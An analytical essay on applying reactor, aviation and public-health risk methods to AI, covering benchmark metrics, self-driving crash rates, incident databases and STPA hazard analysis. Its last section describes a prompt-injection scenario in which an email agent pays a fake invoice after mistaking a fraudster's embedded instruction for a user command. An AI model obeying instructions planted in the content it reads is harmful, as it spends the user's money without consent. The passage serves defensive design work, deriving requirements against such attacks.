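# Applying safety-engineering and public-health risk methods to AI without agreed measures of harm

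## What the borrowed methods need to measure

Safety engineering and public health both have long-established ways to decide whether something is safe enough to build, sell or keep in use. Engineers study how reactors and aircraft could fail. Drug regulators require trials on patients and keep collecting reports of side effects after a medicine reaches the market. In the 2020s, researchers, governments and AI companies began applying the same methods to AI, especially to frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability of their time. The methods come from fields that had largely agreed on what to count, such as deaths, damaged reactor cores, hours flown and patients treated. AI has no such agreed measures, and this is a far bigger problem for some of the methods than for others.

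### The basic terms

An electric kettle can illustrate the main terms. *Harm* is injury or loss to people, property, institutions or the environment, in this case a scald. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, here the boiling water. *Risk* combines how likely a scald is with how severe it would be. *Exposure* is the amount of opportunity for harm, here the number of times people pour from the kettle. It is the denominator of any rate of harm, so twelve scalds in a thousand pours is a far higher rate than twelve in ten million. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after the maker adds a safeguard, such as a locking lid. The *risk threshold* is the level of risk above which nobody may sell the kettle.

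Most of this follows ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for committees that draft safety standards. The guide treats exposure as part of probability, so the chance of harm depends on how often people meet the hazard, whether something then goes wrong, and whether they can still avoid the harm. It defines a safe product as one whose risk is tolerable, rather than one free from all hazards, as in everyday use. Tolerable means accepted "in a given context based on the current values of society", so the limit is a social choice even for ordinary products like kettles.

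Official definitions of harm differ in scope. The ISO/IEC definition covers health, property and the environment. The *Risk Lexicon* (2021), published by Britain's product-safety regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), also includes mental, social and economic damage. The difference matters little for a kettle, but a hiring system that rejects applicants from one ethnic group may harm nobody under the narrower definition and thousands under the wider one.

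### What the methods count at home

Engineers assess risk by working out how a system could fail. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), define risk by which accidents are possible, how probable each one is, and how much damage it would do. One of the NRC's goals is that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of fatal cancer that people nearby already face. Analysts seldom work with that figure directly. They instead calculate core-damage frequency, the number of times per reactor-year that fuel would overheat badly enough that its release would endanger the public. The NRC has a subsidiary goal of no more than one core-damage event in 10,000 reactor-years. Core damage is an indicator, something measurable that stands for a harm, and a chain of physical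 steps (damaged fuel, release, radiation dose, illness) links it to cancer deaths.

In aviation, the more severe a failure would be, the less likely it should be. Under *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance for makers of large aircraft, a "major" failure, which might injure passengers, should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" failure, which would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft, should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

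According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the people who set that last number attributed a tenth of past accidents to aircraft systems, which came to four per ten million hours, and chose a target of fewer than one. They then assumed, as a round number, that a large aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and divided the target by a hundred to get the threshold for each condition.

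The fields that developed these methods also limit how far they trust their own figures. *NUREG-1150*, the NRC's study of five American nuclear plants, warns readers to view core-damage estimates below one in 100,000 reactor-years with caution. The FAA uses calculated probabilities to supplement engineering judgement, and does not use them for some evacuation equipment. Evacuations vary too much to define the scenarios, so the agency instead requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations. This is a useful precedent because it shows that one of the world's most quantitative safety regimes has a routine for cases where it cannot calculate a probability.

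A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. It has no unit of measurement of its own. A kettle maker's safety case might cite spill tests, scald statistics and the strength of the lid, and it has to show why these together are enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety cases lose value when risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model.

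Public-health methods count people. A randomised trial gives a treatment to one group, withholds it from another, and compares the outcomes. If 30 of 1,000 treated patients and 20 of 1,000 untreated patients have a stroke, the relative risk is 1.5. Once a product is in general use, the method is surveillance, the continuous collection and interpretation of reports of harm. These reports describe adverse events, which are harms that follow the use of a product whether or not the product caused them.

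### What AI tests report

Most published evidence on the safety of AI models comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Some measure a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Others measure an attack success rate, the share of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards that produce a harmful answer. Capability benchmarks measure the share of tasks a model can do in areas such as biology or hacking.

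| Measure | What it counts | Out of what | Agreed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core-damage frequency | Accidents that badly damage reactor fuel | Reactor-years | 1 in 10,000 |
| Catastrophic failure rate | Failures that would kill two or more people | Flight hours | About 1 in a billion |
| Relative risk | Patients with a given outcome | Treated patients, against untreated ones | Depends on the drug's benefit |
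| Refusal rate | Harmful requests declined | Requests in the test | None |
| Attack success rate | Attacks that work | Attacks in the test | None |
| Capability score | Tasks solved | Tasks in the test | None |

The first three rows use reactor-years, flight hours and patients as denominators, which exist independently of any test. The last three use test questions, and the test's designers choose how many to include and how hard to make them.

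*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, first posted January 2026) traces the trouble to the way engineers measure risk, which it describes as two steps. Engineers first connect a value to something observable. For the kettle, "people should not get burned" becomes "burns that need treatment". Because nobody knows whether or when such a burn will happen, they then use probability to calculate the expected number of these burns per million pours, with a margin of error.

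A review of 210 AI safety benchmarks found failures at both steps. On the connection to values, only 79 explicitly base their definitions or indicators on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and just 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use. Most (143) rely on a single question and answer, though people use chatbots in long exchanges.

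The main or only result of 166 benchmarks is a pass-or-fail proportion, which some of their designers call the "probability" of unsafe behaviour. It is a probability only for questions drawn at random from that test. Almost all the benchmarks (198) come with an acknowledgement of uncertainty, mostly in a disclaimer. One author coded the benchmarks and a second checked the coding, and they ask readers to take the counts as indicating trends. The imbalance is large enough that a good many coding errors would not remove it.

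The complaint that AI has "no agreed metrics" is too broad because it covers four separate gaps. AI has no common unit of severity, no count of exposure, no validated link from indicator to harm, and no agreed risk threshold. A method can be affected by one of these gaps but not by another.

### No common unit of severity

AI systems can contribute to deaths, fraud, discrimination and a loss of human control over the systems themselves. Ziosi and colleagues observe that such different harms may seem incommensurable, and that developers' safety frameworks mostly judge each risk alone and leave the total implicit. The harms are hard to compare partly because they differ in kind. A bank can refund a fraud victim, but discrimination remains a wrong even when the rejected applicant finds a better job, and it often shows only in a comparison of thousands of decisions. Loss of control has no historical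 record for estimating its frequency or extent, and it could prevent people from correcting the mistake afterwards.

Health economists have a partial answer in the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), equal to one lost year of healthy life. A death counts as one DALY for each year the person would otherwise have lived. An illness counts as its duration in years multiplied by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death).

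Suppose that in one year a chatbot contributes to the death of a 40-year-old who would have lived another 45 years, and to depression in 300 people, lasting six months each, with a disability weight of 0.4. The death accounts for 45 DALYs and the depression for 300 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 60, for a total of 105. Suppose also that criminals use the chatbot to defraud 600 people of $5,000 each, a loss of $3 million. To compare the two kinds of harm, somebody has to put a price on a year of healthy life. At $100,000 per year, the health losses come to $10.5 million, more than three times the fraud losses, but at $20,000 they come to $2.1 million, which is less than the fraud losses.

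The arithmetic is simple, but it depends on substantial judgements. The death of a 40-year-old counts several times as much as the death of an 80-year-old. 300 spells of depression outweigh one death, though a weight of 0.2 for depression would reverse that order. A $5,000 loss counts the same for a pensioner as for a millionaire. Discrimination counts only when it lowers wages or damages health, so the unfairness itself scores zero.

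Loss of control creates another problem for the sum. If the worst outcome killed eight billion people with an average of 40 years left to live, it would cause 320 billion DALYs. At any probability above about one in three billion, its expected DALYs would exceed those from everything else in the example, so the total would depend mostly on a guess at that probability.

### No count of exposure

OPSS lists the risk per unit of exposure and the level of exposure as separate things to identify, and both are hard to determine for AI. A likelihood of one in a hundred means little without a unit of exposure. For self-driving cars the unit can be a mile, but for a chatbot it might be a question, a conversation or a user, and for a model that works on its own for hours it might be a task.

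*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) points out that engineers assess a system within a defined range of operating conditions, which general-purpose models lack. Khlaaf argues that these models have so many possible applications that their risk is "intractable" to evaluate. Data on actual use would help, but Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders often have to reconstruct it from surveys, public registries and what companies volunteer. A few developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have published high-level usage statistics.

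Yu and colleagues show that even a rough count of how often people make each kind of request can greatly change a comparison of risks. On one benchmark, the model Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of requests for sexual content and 84.8% of requests involving violence or extremism, so its performance on the two looks nearly equal. But in WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot exchanges, sexual content made up 5.93% of queries and violence or extremism 0.79%. Multiplying these shares by the share of requests not refused gives about 12 unrefused sexual requests per thousand queries and about one violent or extremist request, a tenfold difference that the refusal rates alone don't show.

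The paper acknowledges that WildChat is not a representative sample. The multiplication also assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as test requests. It does not account for severity, which matters because one plan for an attack may matter more than any amount of erotica.

### No validated link from indicator to harm

Core-damage frequency is useful because physicists can trace damaged fuel to a dose of radiation. An AI score usually can't be traced to harm in this way. Yu and colleagues give the example of a toxicity score, a machine rating of how offensive a text is, that falls from 0.48 to 0.23. Nobody knows whether users suffer half the harm, because nobody has checked the scale against what happens to them. Capability tests have a related weakness. Ziosi and colleagues stress that these tests establish what a model can do, but the risk also depends on who uses it, for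 what, and against which defences.

Hardware engineers can apply bench-test results to parts in the field because parts wear out at random, at measured rates. Khlaaf argues that software instead fails systematically, meaning that a design flaw produces the same failure whenever the conditions for it recur. A failure rate measured on one set of prompts therefore may not hold for another.

Yu and colleagues show what a full link would involve by converting one test score into a dollar amount. Attacks that tried to extract copyrighted material from GPT-4 Turbo succeeded 0.6% of the time. They multiply this rate by the share of queries that resemble such attacks (about 1%), the share of alleged infringements that reach court (about 0.2%), the number of queries per year on a platform with a thousand daily users (about 3.6 million) and a typical court award ($31,591). The result is a liability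 of roughly $10,000 a year.

They offer it as an illustration, and it has clear weaknesses. The 1% covers attacks of every kind, since no figure exists for copyright alone. The award is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, but an expected loss should use the ordinary average, which is raised by a few awards in the millions. If the awards are normally distributed on that scale, the average is more than ten times higher than the midpoint, and the liability exceeds $100,000. The sum also measures what a company might pay rather than what authors lose. Still, each doubtful number is visible, so someone can replace it with a better one.

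### No agreed risk threshold

Aviation regulators set limits on the probability of a given harm. Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. Once a model can do something dangerous, such as give substantial help with a biological weapon, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. Ziosi and colleagues note that these thresholds capture whether harm is possible but often leave out the circumstances that determine how likely it is. Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a baseline, and some use their own previous model or a competitor's as the baseline. Each release can then pass as a small increase in risk even as the total risk grows.

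British safety law sets another kind of limit by requiring risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test dates from a 1949 court judgment on the death of a coal miner. Whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the next measure would take money, time or trouble grossly out of proportion to the reduction in risk. In practice the rule operates between two fixed levels. For the British nuclear industry, Ziosi and colleagues put the upper level at a one in 10,000 risk of death per plant-year, above which the risk is unacceptable, and the lower level at one in a million, below which it is broadly acceptable.

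In the kettle example, using invented figures, a locking lid costs £2, so fitting it to a million kettles costs £2 million. It would prevent 40 serious scalds, which the maker values at £25,000 each, or £1 million in total. The lid would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, the maker would probably still have to fit it, because a cost of twice the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate, though the law sets no exact ratio.

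An AI developer deciding whether to add another filter to a model's answers knows fairly well how much it would add to the computing bill and which legitimate users it would wrongly turn away. For the other side of this comparison, the developer needs the number of harms prevented and a value for each, which depend on the missing exposure counts, links and units of severity. For familiar hazards, British regulators often avoid this calculation by asking whether a firm follows established good practice. AI developers can use this approach too, but good practice for frontier models is only a few years old and changes with each generation.

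## Self-driving cars and deepfakes: incident counts with and without a denominator

AI systems generally lack exposure counts, and self-driving cars are the clearest exception. Road-safety researchers have long measured crashes per mile driven, and that unit is the same whether a person or a computer is driving. Using miles as the denominator also lets statisticians calculate how many miles of driving are needed to show that a car is safe.

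### The rule of three

Suppose a car has driven n miles and killed nobody. Its true death rate need not be zero, since it may have been lucky. Call the chance of a death in any one mile p, and assume that every mile carries the same chance, independently of the others. The chance of completing all n miles without a death is then (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly reject any value of p that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest value left is the one for which

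(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. If people pour from a new kettle 300 times without a scald, the true rate could still be as high as one scald per hundred pours.

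In their 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news article about the report, gives the human benchmark as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to cover without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than twelve years to do this. At the time, the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, that record would have been consistent with a death rate about 200 times the human one. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety before the cars went on sale.

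Driving 275 million miles without a death would only show that the cars are probably no worse than human drivers. A single death along the way would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. RAND estimates that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take about five billion miles, though *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this figure relies on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for such small numbers of crashes. The derivation also assumes that p never changes, but developers keep updating their software, and strictly each new version starts again from zero miles.

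### Driverless cars against human drivers

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly RAND's distance. At RAND's benchmark rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over that distance, so even a much safer fleet would be hard to distinguish from one that had been lucky. Waymo acknowledges that it still has too few miles for a result on deaths alone, and compares more common outcomes instead. Its figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance.

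The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published its own comparison with human drivers in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the underlying crash rates.

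| Crashes per million miles | Driverless Waymo cars | Human drivers | Difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | Waymo |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | Waymo |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | Waymo |
| Police-reportable | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | IIHS, TechSpot |

Most of the dispute concerns the crash rates for human drivers. Self-driving car companies have had to report even trivial contacts, while about half of all human crashes and a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for this underreporting. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's reduction relative to human drivers would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the human rates for airbag deployments and serious injuries, which probably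 makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

The human average also includes drunk and drowsy drivers and people in old cars. A sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard to beat, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so that comparison lacks a denominator on the human side. Researchers have used insurance claims to check the effect of newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles. In it, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

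The human rate of injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, so Waymo weights the human figures by where its own cars drive. It makes no comparable adjustment for the time of day. The results are limited evidence about driving elsewhere, because the comparison excludes freeways and none of the cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

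Many driverless cars are also empty, so they have nobody inside to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found no passenger in 52% of driverless crashes. Among the crashes Jang compared, about 28% of driverless ones involved an injury, against 66% of those with human drivers. The driverless share rises to 44% when the car is occupied, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians, and that airbags deploy in empty cars too. The fall in airbag crashes is equally large, which is good evidence that empty seats don't explain the whole result, though they probably make the injury figures look better. None of these objections looks big enough to reverse the overall finding.

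IIHS could make this comparison only for Waymo. Federal rules require operators to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS notes that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, and 10 for its rival Zoox, but could not calculate a crash rate for either.

Jang avoids this problem by comparing the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, which requires no mileage data. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path make up less than half as large a share of driverless-car crashes as of human-driver crashes. Single-vehicle crashes also make up a smaller share. These shares cannot show whether driverless cars crash more or less often overall.

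For rear-end crashes, Jang uses the number of times a car is hit from behind as a proxy for how much it is on the road. Driverless cars ran into the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind, compared with 100 times for human drivers. The method would exaggerate the difference if driverless cars were hit more often because they braked abruptly, but Jang found no sign of this in how the cars were moving at impact.

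Even here, the numerator depends on how a serious crash is defined. If every crash that ends with a tow counts as serious, reversing crashes make up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human-driven ones. Companies often tow a driverless car because it cannot resume driving itself. When Jang counted only crashes in which the other vehicle was towed, no reversing crashes remained in the sample.

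### Incident records and the six phases

For most AI harms, researchers have neither compulsory reports nor a measure of use comparable to miles driven. They often rely on the AI Incident Database (AIID), to which volunteers submit incidents found mostly in the press. In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes such news-based collections as covering a broad range of harms but thin on any specific topic.

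Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, examine what anyone can infer from these records. The number of recorded incidents is, in effect, a product:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms reported

If incident records double, the technology may have become more dangerous, more people may be using it, or journalists may be paying more attention. Epidemiologists face the same problem when the number of recorded infections depends on how many people get tested. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments classified outbreaks into phases because they had to act before they had reliable counts. Abraham and colleagues propose six phases for AI incidents, each with a different suggested policy response, from monitoring to audits and sustained enforcement. Their rules for assigning each month to a phase are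 based on how far the month is above or below the series' average and on the short-term trend.

| Phase | Intended meaning | Rule for a month |
|---|---|---|
| No Evidenced Occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, perhaps for lack of detection | No incidents |
| Rare Occurrence | Incidents are sporadic and their rate is very low | Low score, rising |
| Rapid Expansion and Unmitigated | Incidents are growing faster than use | Any score, rising |
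| Endemic and Unmitigated | The rate is persistently high | High score, not rising |
| Endemic and Mitigated | Incidents continue, but with a lower rate and less severity | Middling score, not rising |
| Rare and Mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild, and controls work | Low score, not rising |

The rules cover much less than the labels imply. They leave out severity and safeguards, so a month can count as "mitigated" just because it had few incidents. The score also compares a technology only with its own past, so one that had always been dangerous could look the same as one that had always been safe.

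Before applying the rules, Abraham and colleagues try to correct the counts in three ways. Because reports arrive late, they scale up the counts for recent months according to past delays. If only a fifth of a month's incidents normally reach the database by this point, two recorded incidents become ten. They then divide by a measure of exposure where they have one. For deepfakes, they also use Google searches to estimate how much public attention inflates the count. They don't make this adjustment for self-driving cars, reasoning that bursts of coverage are short.

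### Press records against California's collision reports

The self-driving data allow a direct test because California requires companies testing these cars to report collisions within ten days and file their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the official collisions with AIID's incidents over a period they describe as 85 overlapping months. Their stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74 months, and they do not explain the difference.

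AIID had between zero and four incidents a month, and California had between zero and 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Allowing for a two-month lag in press reports raised it to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

They also assigned phases to each series separately, and the phases matched in 15.3% of months. Some matches would occur by luck, so they calculated Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over chance. Chance alone would have produced 9.7% agreement here, so

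kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two series could not match in 46 of the 85 months, because AIID had no incidents in those months and the official series never received the "no evidence" label. Of the other 39 months, 13 matched. If California's phases were spread across those 39 months as they were across all 85, kappa for the 39 alone would be about 0.15, which is still poor.

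One accident shows why the series diverge. In October 2023 a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged her. The company suspended operations, so its collisions in the official record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The AIID average for the following six months rose slightly as coverage of the affair spread, so an official relying on press incidents would have seen no sign that the fleet had stopped.

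Severity ratings do not solve the problem, because the paper takes them from an AIID field that rates national-security impact. None of the 75 self-driving incidents in the database is in the top category, not even the 2018 Uber crash that killed a pedestrian. The next category down has only three incidents, one of which concerns the navigation app Waze during a wildfire.

Accounting for mileage changes the trend in self-driving car incidents, though the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. California's monthly figures cover 23.4 million miles from December 2020 to November 2024. The raw number of AIID incidents was flat over that period, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the incidents reflect more driving rather than more dangerous driving. But the p-value was 0.274, so if there were no real trend,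 chance would produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time. The average rate was only 1.67 incidents per million miles, so the estimated fall would be large if real, but the data are also compatible with no change or a modest rise. The rate also divides incidents from several states by miles from California alone.

### Deepfakes and GitHub stars

Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI, have no measure of exposure equivalent to miles driven. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. To estimate exposure, they added up the stars of eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and "star" projects they like. They halved each star's value every two years to allow for old software falling out of use.

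They then predicted each month's incidents from this index, Google searches for "deepfake", and a smooth curve over time. They measured excess risk as the logarithm of the ratio of actual to predicted incidents. An algorithm that detects shifts in the average level of this measure found one in March 2022. Over the remaining 43 months of data, the measure averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its mean for the whole period. The raw counts did not surge until 2023.

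The date of the break is uncertain. Abraham and colleagues attribute the break to the release of face-swapping tools such as Roop, but in their own list of tools they describe Roop as the trigger of a "2023 viral explosion". If stars lose value faster, the main break moves to February 2022, and a re-run with the original two-year half-life puts it in September 2021. With a more sensitive setting of the algorithm, the raised level starts in January 2023 and falls almost to average in February 2025. The 43 months are a segment with a raised average, and a separate grouping classes 13 of them as low-risk. The safer finding is that the measure was generally higher after 2022 than before 2020.

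The word "unmitigated" is also a judgement. Under Abraham and colleagues' six-phase rules, the 43 months count as Endemic and Mitigated. The researchers relabelled them Endemic and Unmitigated because no outside intervention had been shown to reduce the risk. A regulator might treat the two labels quite differently.

They also compare the three months before an August 2020 TikTok policy with the three months after, and report that the policy significantly reduced deepfake risk. At that time the database gained 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month. A three-month window would contain less than one incident on average, so a single news story could create or remove the effect.

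A stand-in for exposure has to grow in proportion to use, but it can be much larger or smaller than the true number. If the true number of deepfakes were always a thousand times the star index, dividing by stars would still give the correct trend. However, there is little reason to expect stars to grow in proportion to use. A person can star a project without ever running it, or use one tool to make thousands of fakes, and many people make deepfakes with commercial apps that have no stars. If use and incidents both quadruple while stars only double, the rate per star doubles even though each deepfake is no more dangerous than before.

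At the end of the series, by contrast, the count was high but the adjusted risk was not. From February to September 2025 the database gained 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in any period, yet the adjusted risk was near its average because the star index had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the risk returned to normal or the denominator just grew faster than the incidents.

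Stars can still help to rule out growth in the supply of tools as the only reason incidents rose. Recorded incidents rose from about 0.2 a month before mid-2020 to 6.5 a month after March 2022, roughly thirtyfold. If the supply of tools grew much less than that, something else must have contributed. People may have used each tool more, done more harm with each use, or reported more of the harm. To separate these explanations, researchers would need data from the platforms, app makers and victims, or at least several unrelated proxies that gave similar results.

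### How independent was the expert reading?

Abraham and colleagues accept that their statistics are inadequate on their own, and propose that panels of experts use the statistics to declare phases, much as health authorities declare epidemics. Such declarations are in demand. A post on AIID's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and within days the *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found it on an industrial scale.

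The evidence for expert reading comes from the self-driving case. Abraham and colleagues state in their conference abstract that expert reading of the same data "recovers regime boundaries the statistics miss". They read the AIID reports themselves, without a panel, and set aside Tesla incidents because a human was supervising the car. They picked three turning points: Waymo's earliest incident in the database, from February 2016, a Cruise collision in June 2022, and the Cruise accident of October 2023.

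The experts say that the February 2016 incident "marked the introduction of AV risk to California". But Jang cites an analysis of California crash reports going back to September 2014, and *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) mentions a 2015 study that had already calculated a crash rate from such reports. The risk therefore arrived at least 17 months before the experts' date, which is the date of Waymo's earliest entry in AIID.

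The other two dates are June 2022 and October 2023. In the official collisions, the algorithm found breaks at April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023 and November 2024, so June 2022 is six months after the nearest break and October 2023 is two months after. It is hard to say whether these are successes, because the paper set no margin of error in advance. If six months counts as a match, a date picked at random between January 2019 and February 2025 would match about three times in four. Using AIID alone, the algorithm found two of the official breaks exactly, February 2021 and November 2024. The best evidence for the expert reading is October 2023, because the official series for Cruise alone has a break at that month. But the suspension of Cruise that month was one of the best-known events in the industry, and anyone who followed the news could have named it.

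The reading was not independent either. Abraham and colleagues had already analysed the California data when they wrote up their choice of events. They left out company safety reports to see what AIID could show by itself, but they still knew the collision record, which could have affected which stories seemed important to them even if they were trying to be fair. There is also no sign that they fixed the number of turning points, or the method for choosing them, beforehand.

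They also assume that companies seldom make their cars more dangerous, so changes in total risk come mainly from changes in mileage. A reading based on that assumption cannot show that the cars have become less safe per mile. The paper concedes that the experts identified changes in deployment rather than in underlying risk. That falls well short of the "grounded declarations of incident risk" in its conclusion to the case.

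This matters because the self-driving case was supposed to justify trusting experts on harms such as deepfakes, where there is no official record to check their judgements against. A fair test would give AIID reports to several experts who had not seen the collision data, and ask each to mark the turning points independently. The organisers would set the margin of error beforehand, and preferably use months whose figures California had not yet published. They could then calculate kappa for the experts as well.

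## Hazard analysis of AI systems: finding failures without assigning probabilities

Incident records cover only harms that have already happened and been reported. Hazard analysis starts earlier, often while a system is still being designed, and lists the ways the system could cause harm. Analysts can make this list without failure rates, exposure counts or a unit of severity, so hazard analysis is a natural method to try on AI. They need those measures later, to rank the hazards. They also need to know what is part of the system, which is hard to say for a general-purpose model.

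### Three ways to make the list

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), analysts go through the parts of a system or the steps of a process and record how each could fail (the failure mode), what would cause the failure, what would follow, and how people would notice it. For a kettle, they might record that the lid latch could crack because the plastic is brittle, that boiling water would then spill during pouring, and that a pull test in the factory would catch the problem.

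Chemical companies developed the *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP) for their plants. A team goes through the design section by section and combines each important quantity, such as flow or temperature, with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than". For the kettle, "no water" prompts the team to consider the heating element burning dry, and "other than water" prompts them to consider somebody heating milk. AI researchers have made little use of HAZOP. Khlaaf cites one of the few attempts, a 2015 adaptation for checking the test data of computer-vision systems.

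*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) grew out of the engineer Nancy Leveson's work on accidents in which no part had broken. Analysts treat safety as a matter of control. People, organisations and programs give commands and receive feedback, and an accident can follow when a command is wrong for the circumstances. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages: define the losses and hazards, map who controls what, find the commands that could be unsafe, and work out what could cause them. "Hazard" has a narrower meaning here than usual: a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough.

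### An agent that reads email and makes purchases

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that reads a user's email and buys things on the user's behalf. The first stage of STPA is to list the losses that the people affected would not accept:

- L1: Somebody loses money.
- L2: Private information reaches the wrong person.
- L3: The user goes without something they need.

The analysts then identify states of the system that could lead to these losses:

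- H1: The agent commits money to an order the user does not want (L1).
- H2: A message from the agent contains information its recipient should not have (L2).
- H3: An order the user relies on does not arrive (L3).

Analysts restate each hazard as a constraint, such as "the agent must not commit money to an order the user does not want". They can then trace every later finding back to a constraint.

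In the second stage they draw the control structure. The user instructs the agent, sets a spending limit and approves orders. The agent sends commands to the mail service and shops. The payment company can block a charge, and the developer can change the model or its standing instructions. Feedback comes as order confirmations, bank alerts and emails. The drawing already shows a weakness, because the inbox is the agent's main source of feedback and anyone with the address can write to it.

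The third stage takes each command, or control action, and considers four ways it could be unsafe.

| Control action | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent places an order | Medicine runs out (H3) | Agent pays a fake invoice (H1) | Agent orders before the user approves (H1) | Free trial runs on into a paid subscription (H1) |
| Agent sends an email | Courier never learns of a new address (H3) | Agent sends a bank statement to a shop (H2) | Agent accepts an offer before checking the price (H1) | Agent keeps copying in a former partner (H2) |
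| User approves an order | User misses the request and the order lapses (H3) | User approves a fraudulent order (H1) | User approves after the price has risen (H1) | One approval stays valid for later orders (H1) |

In the fourth stage, analysts look for causal scenarios. The agent might pay a fake invoice because a fraudster's email contains an instruction that the agent mistakes for a command from the user. The agent might make the same mistake without any attack if the user asks it to summarize a thread in which a colleague wrote "please pay this". The user might approve the payment because the agent asks for approval forty times a day and the user has stopped reading the requests. In another scenario, the shop, the spam filter and the agent all work as their designers intended, but the shop's confirmation lands in the spam folder, so the agent concludes that the order failed and orders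 again.

These scenarios lead to safety requirements:

- The payment service must check that the user approved this payee and this amount. It must not rely on the agent's word.
- Text in an email must never count as approval.
- The agent must check the shop's own order list before repeating an order.
- The agent should ask for approval only for new payees or for amounts above a limit, so that the user keeps reading the requests.

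The last requirement loosens the first. Nobody has had to estimate a probability so far, but whoever sets the limit, whether at £20 or £200, is already judging how much risk is tolerable.

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) go further by turning requirements into rules that software outside the agent can enforce. In their example, a calendar agent moves a work meeting and tells the user's colleagues that it clashed with an appointment for a sexually transmitted disease. One rule forbids any email containing private details that the recipient should not see. Another requires the agent to email every attendee after every change. The software would check each action the agent attempts and then block it, require it, allow it or ask the user.

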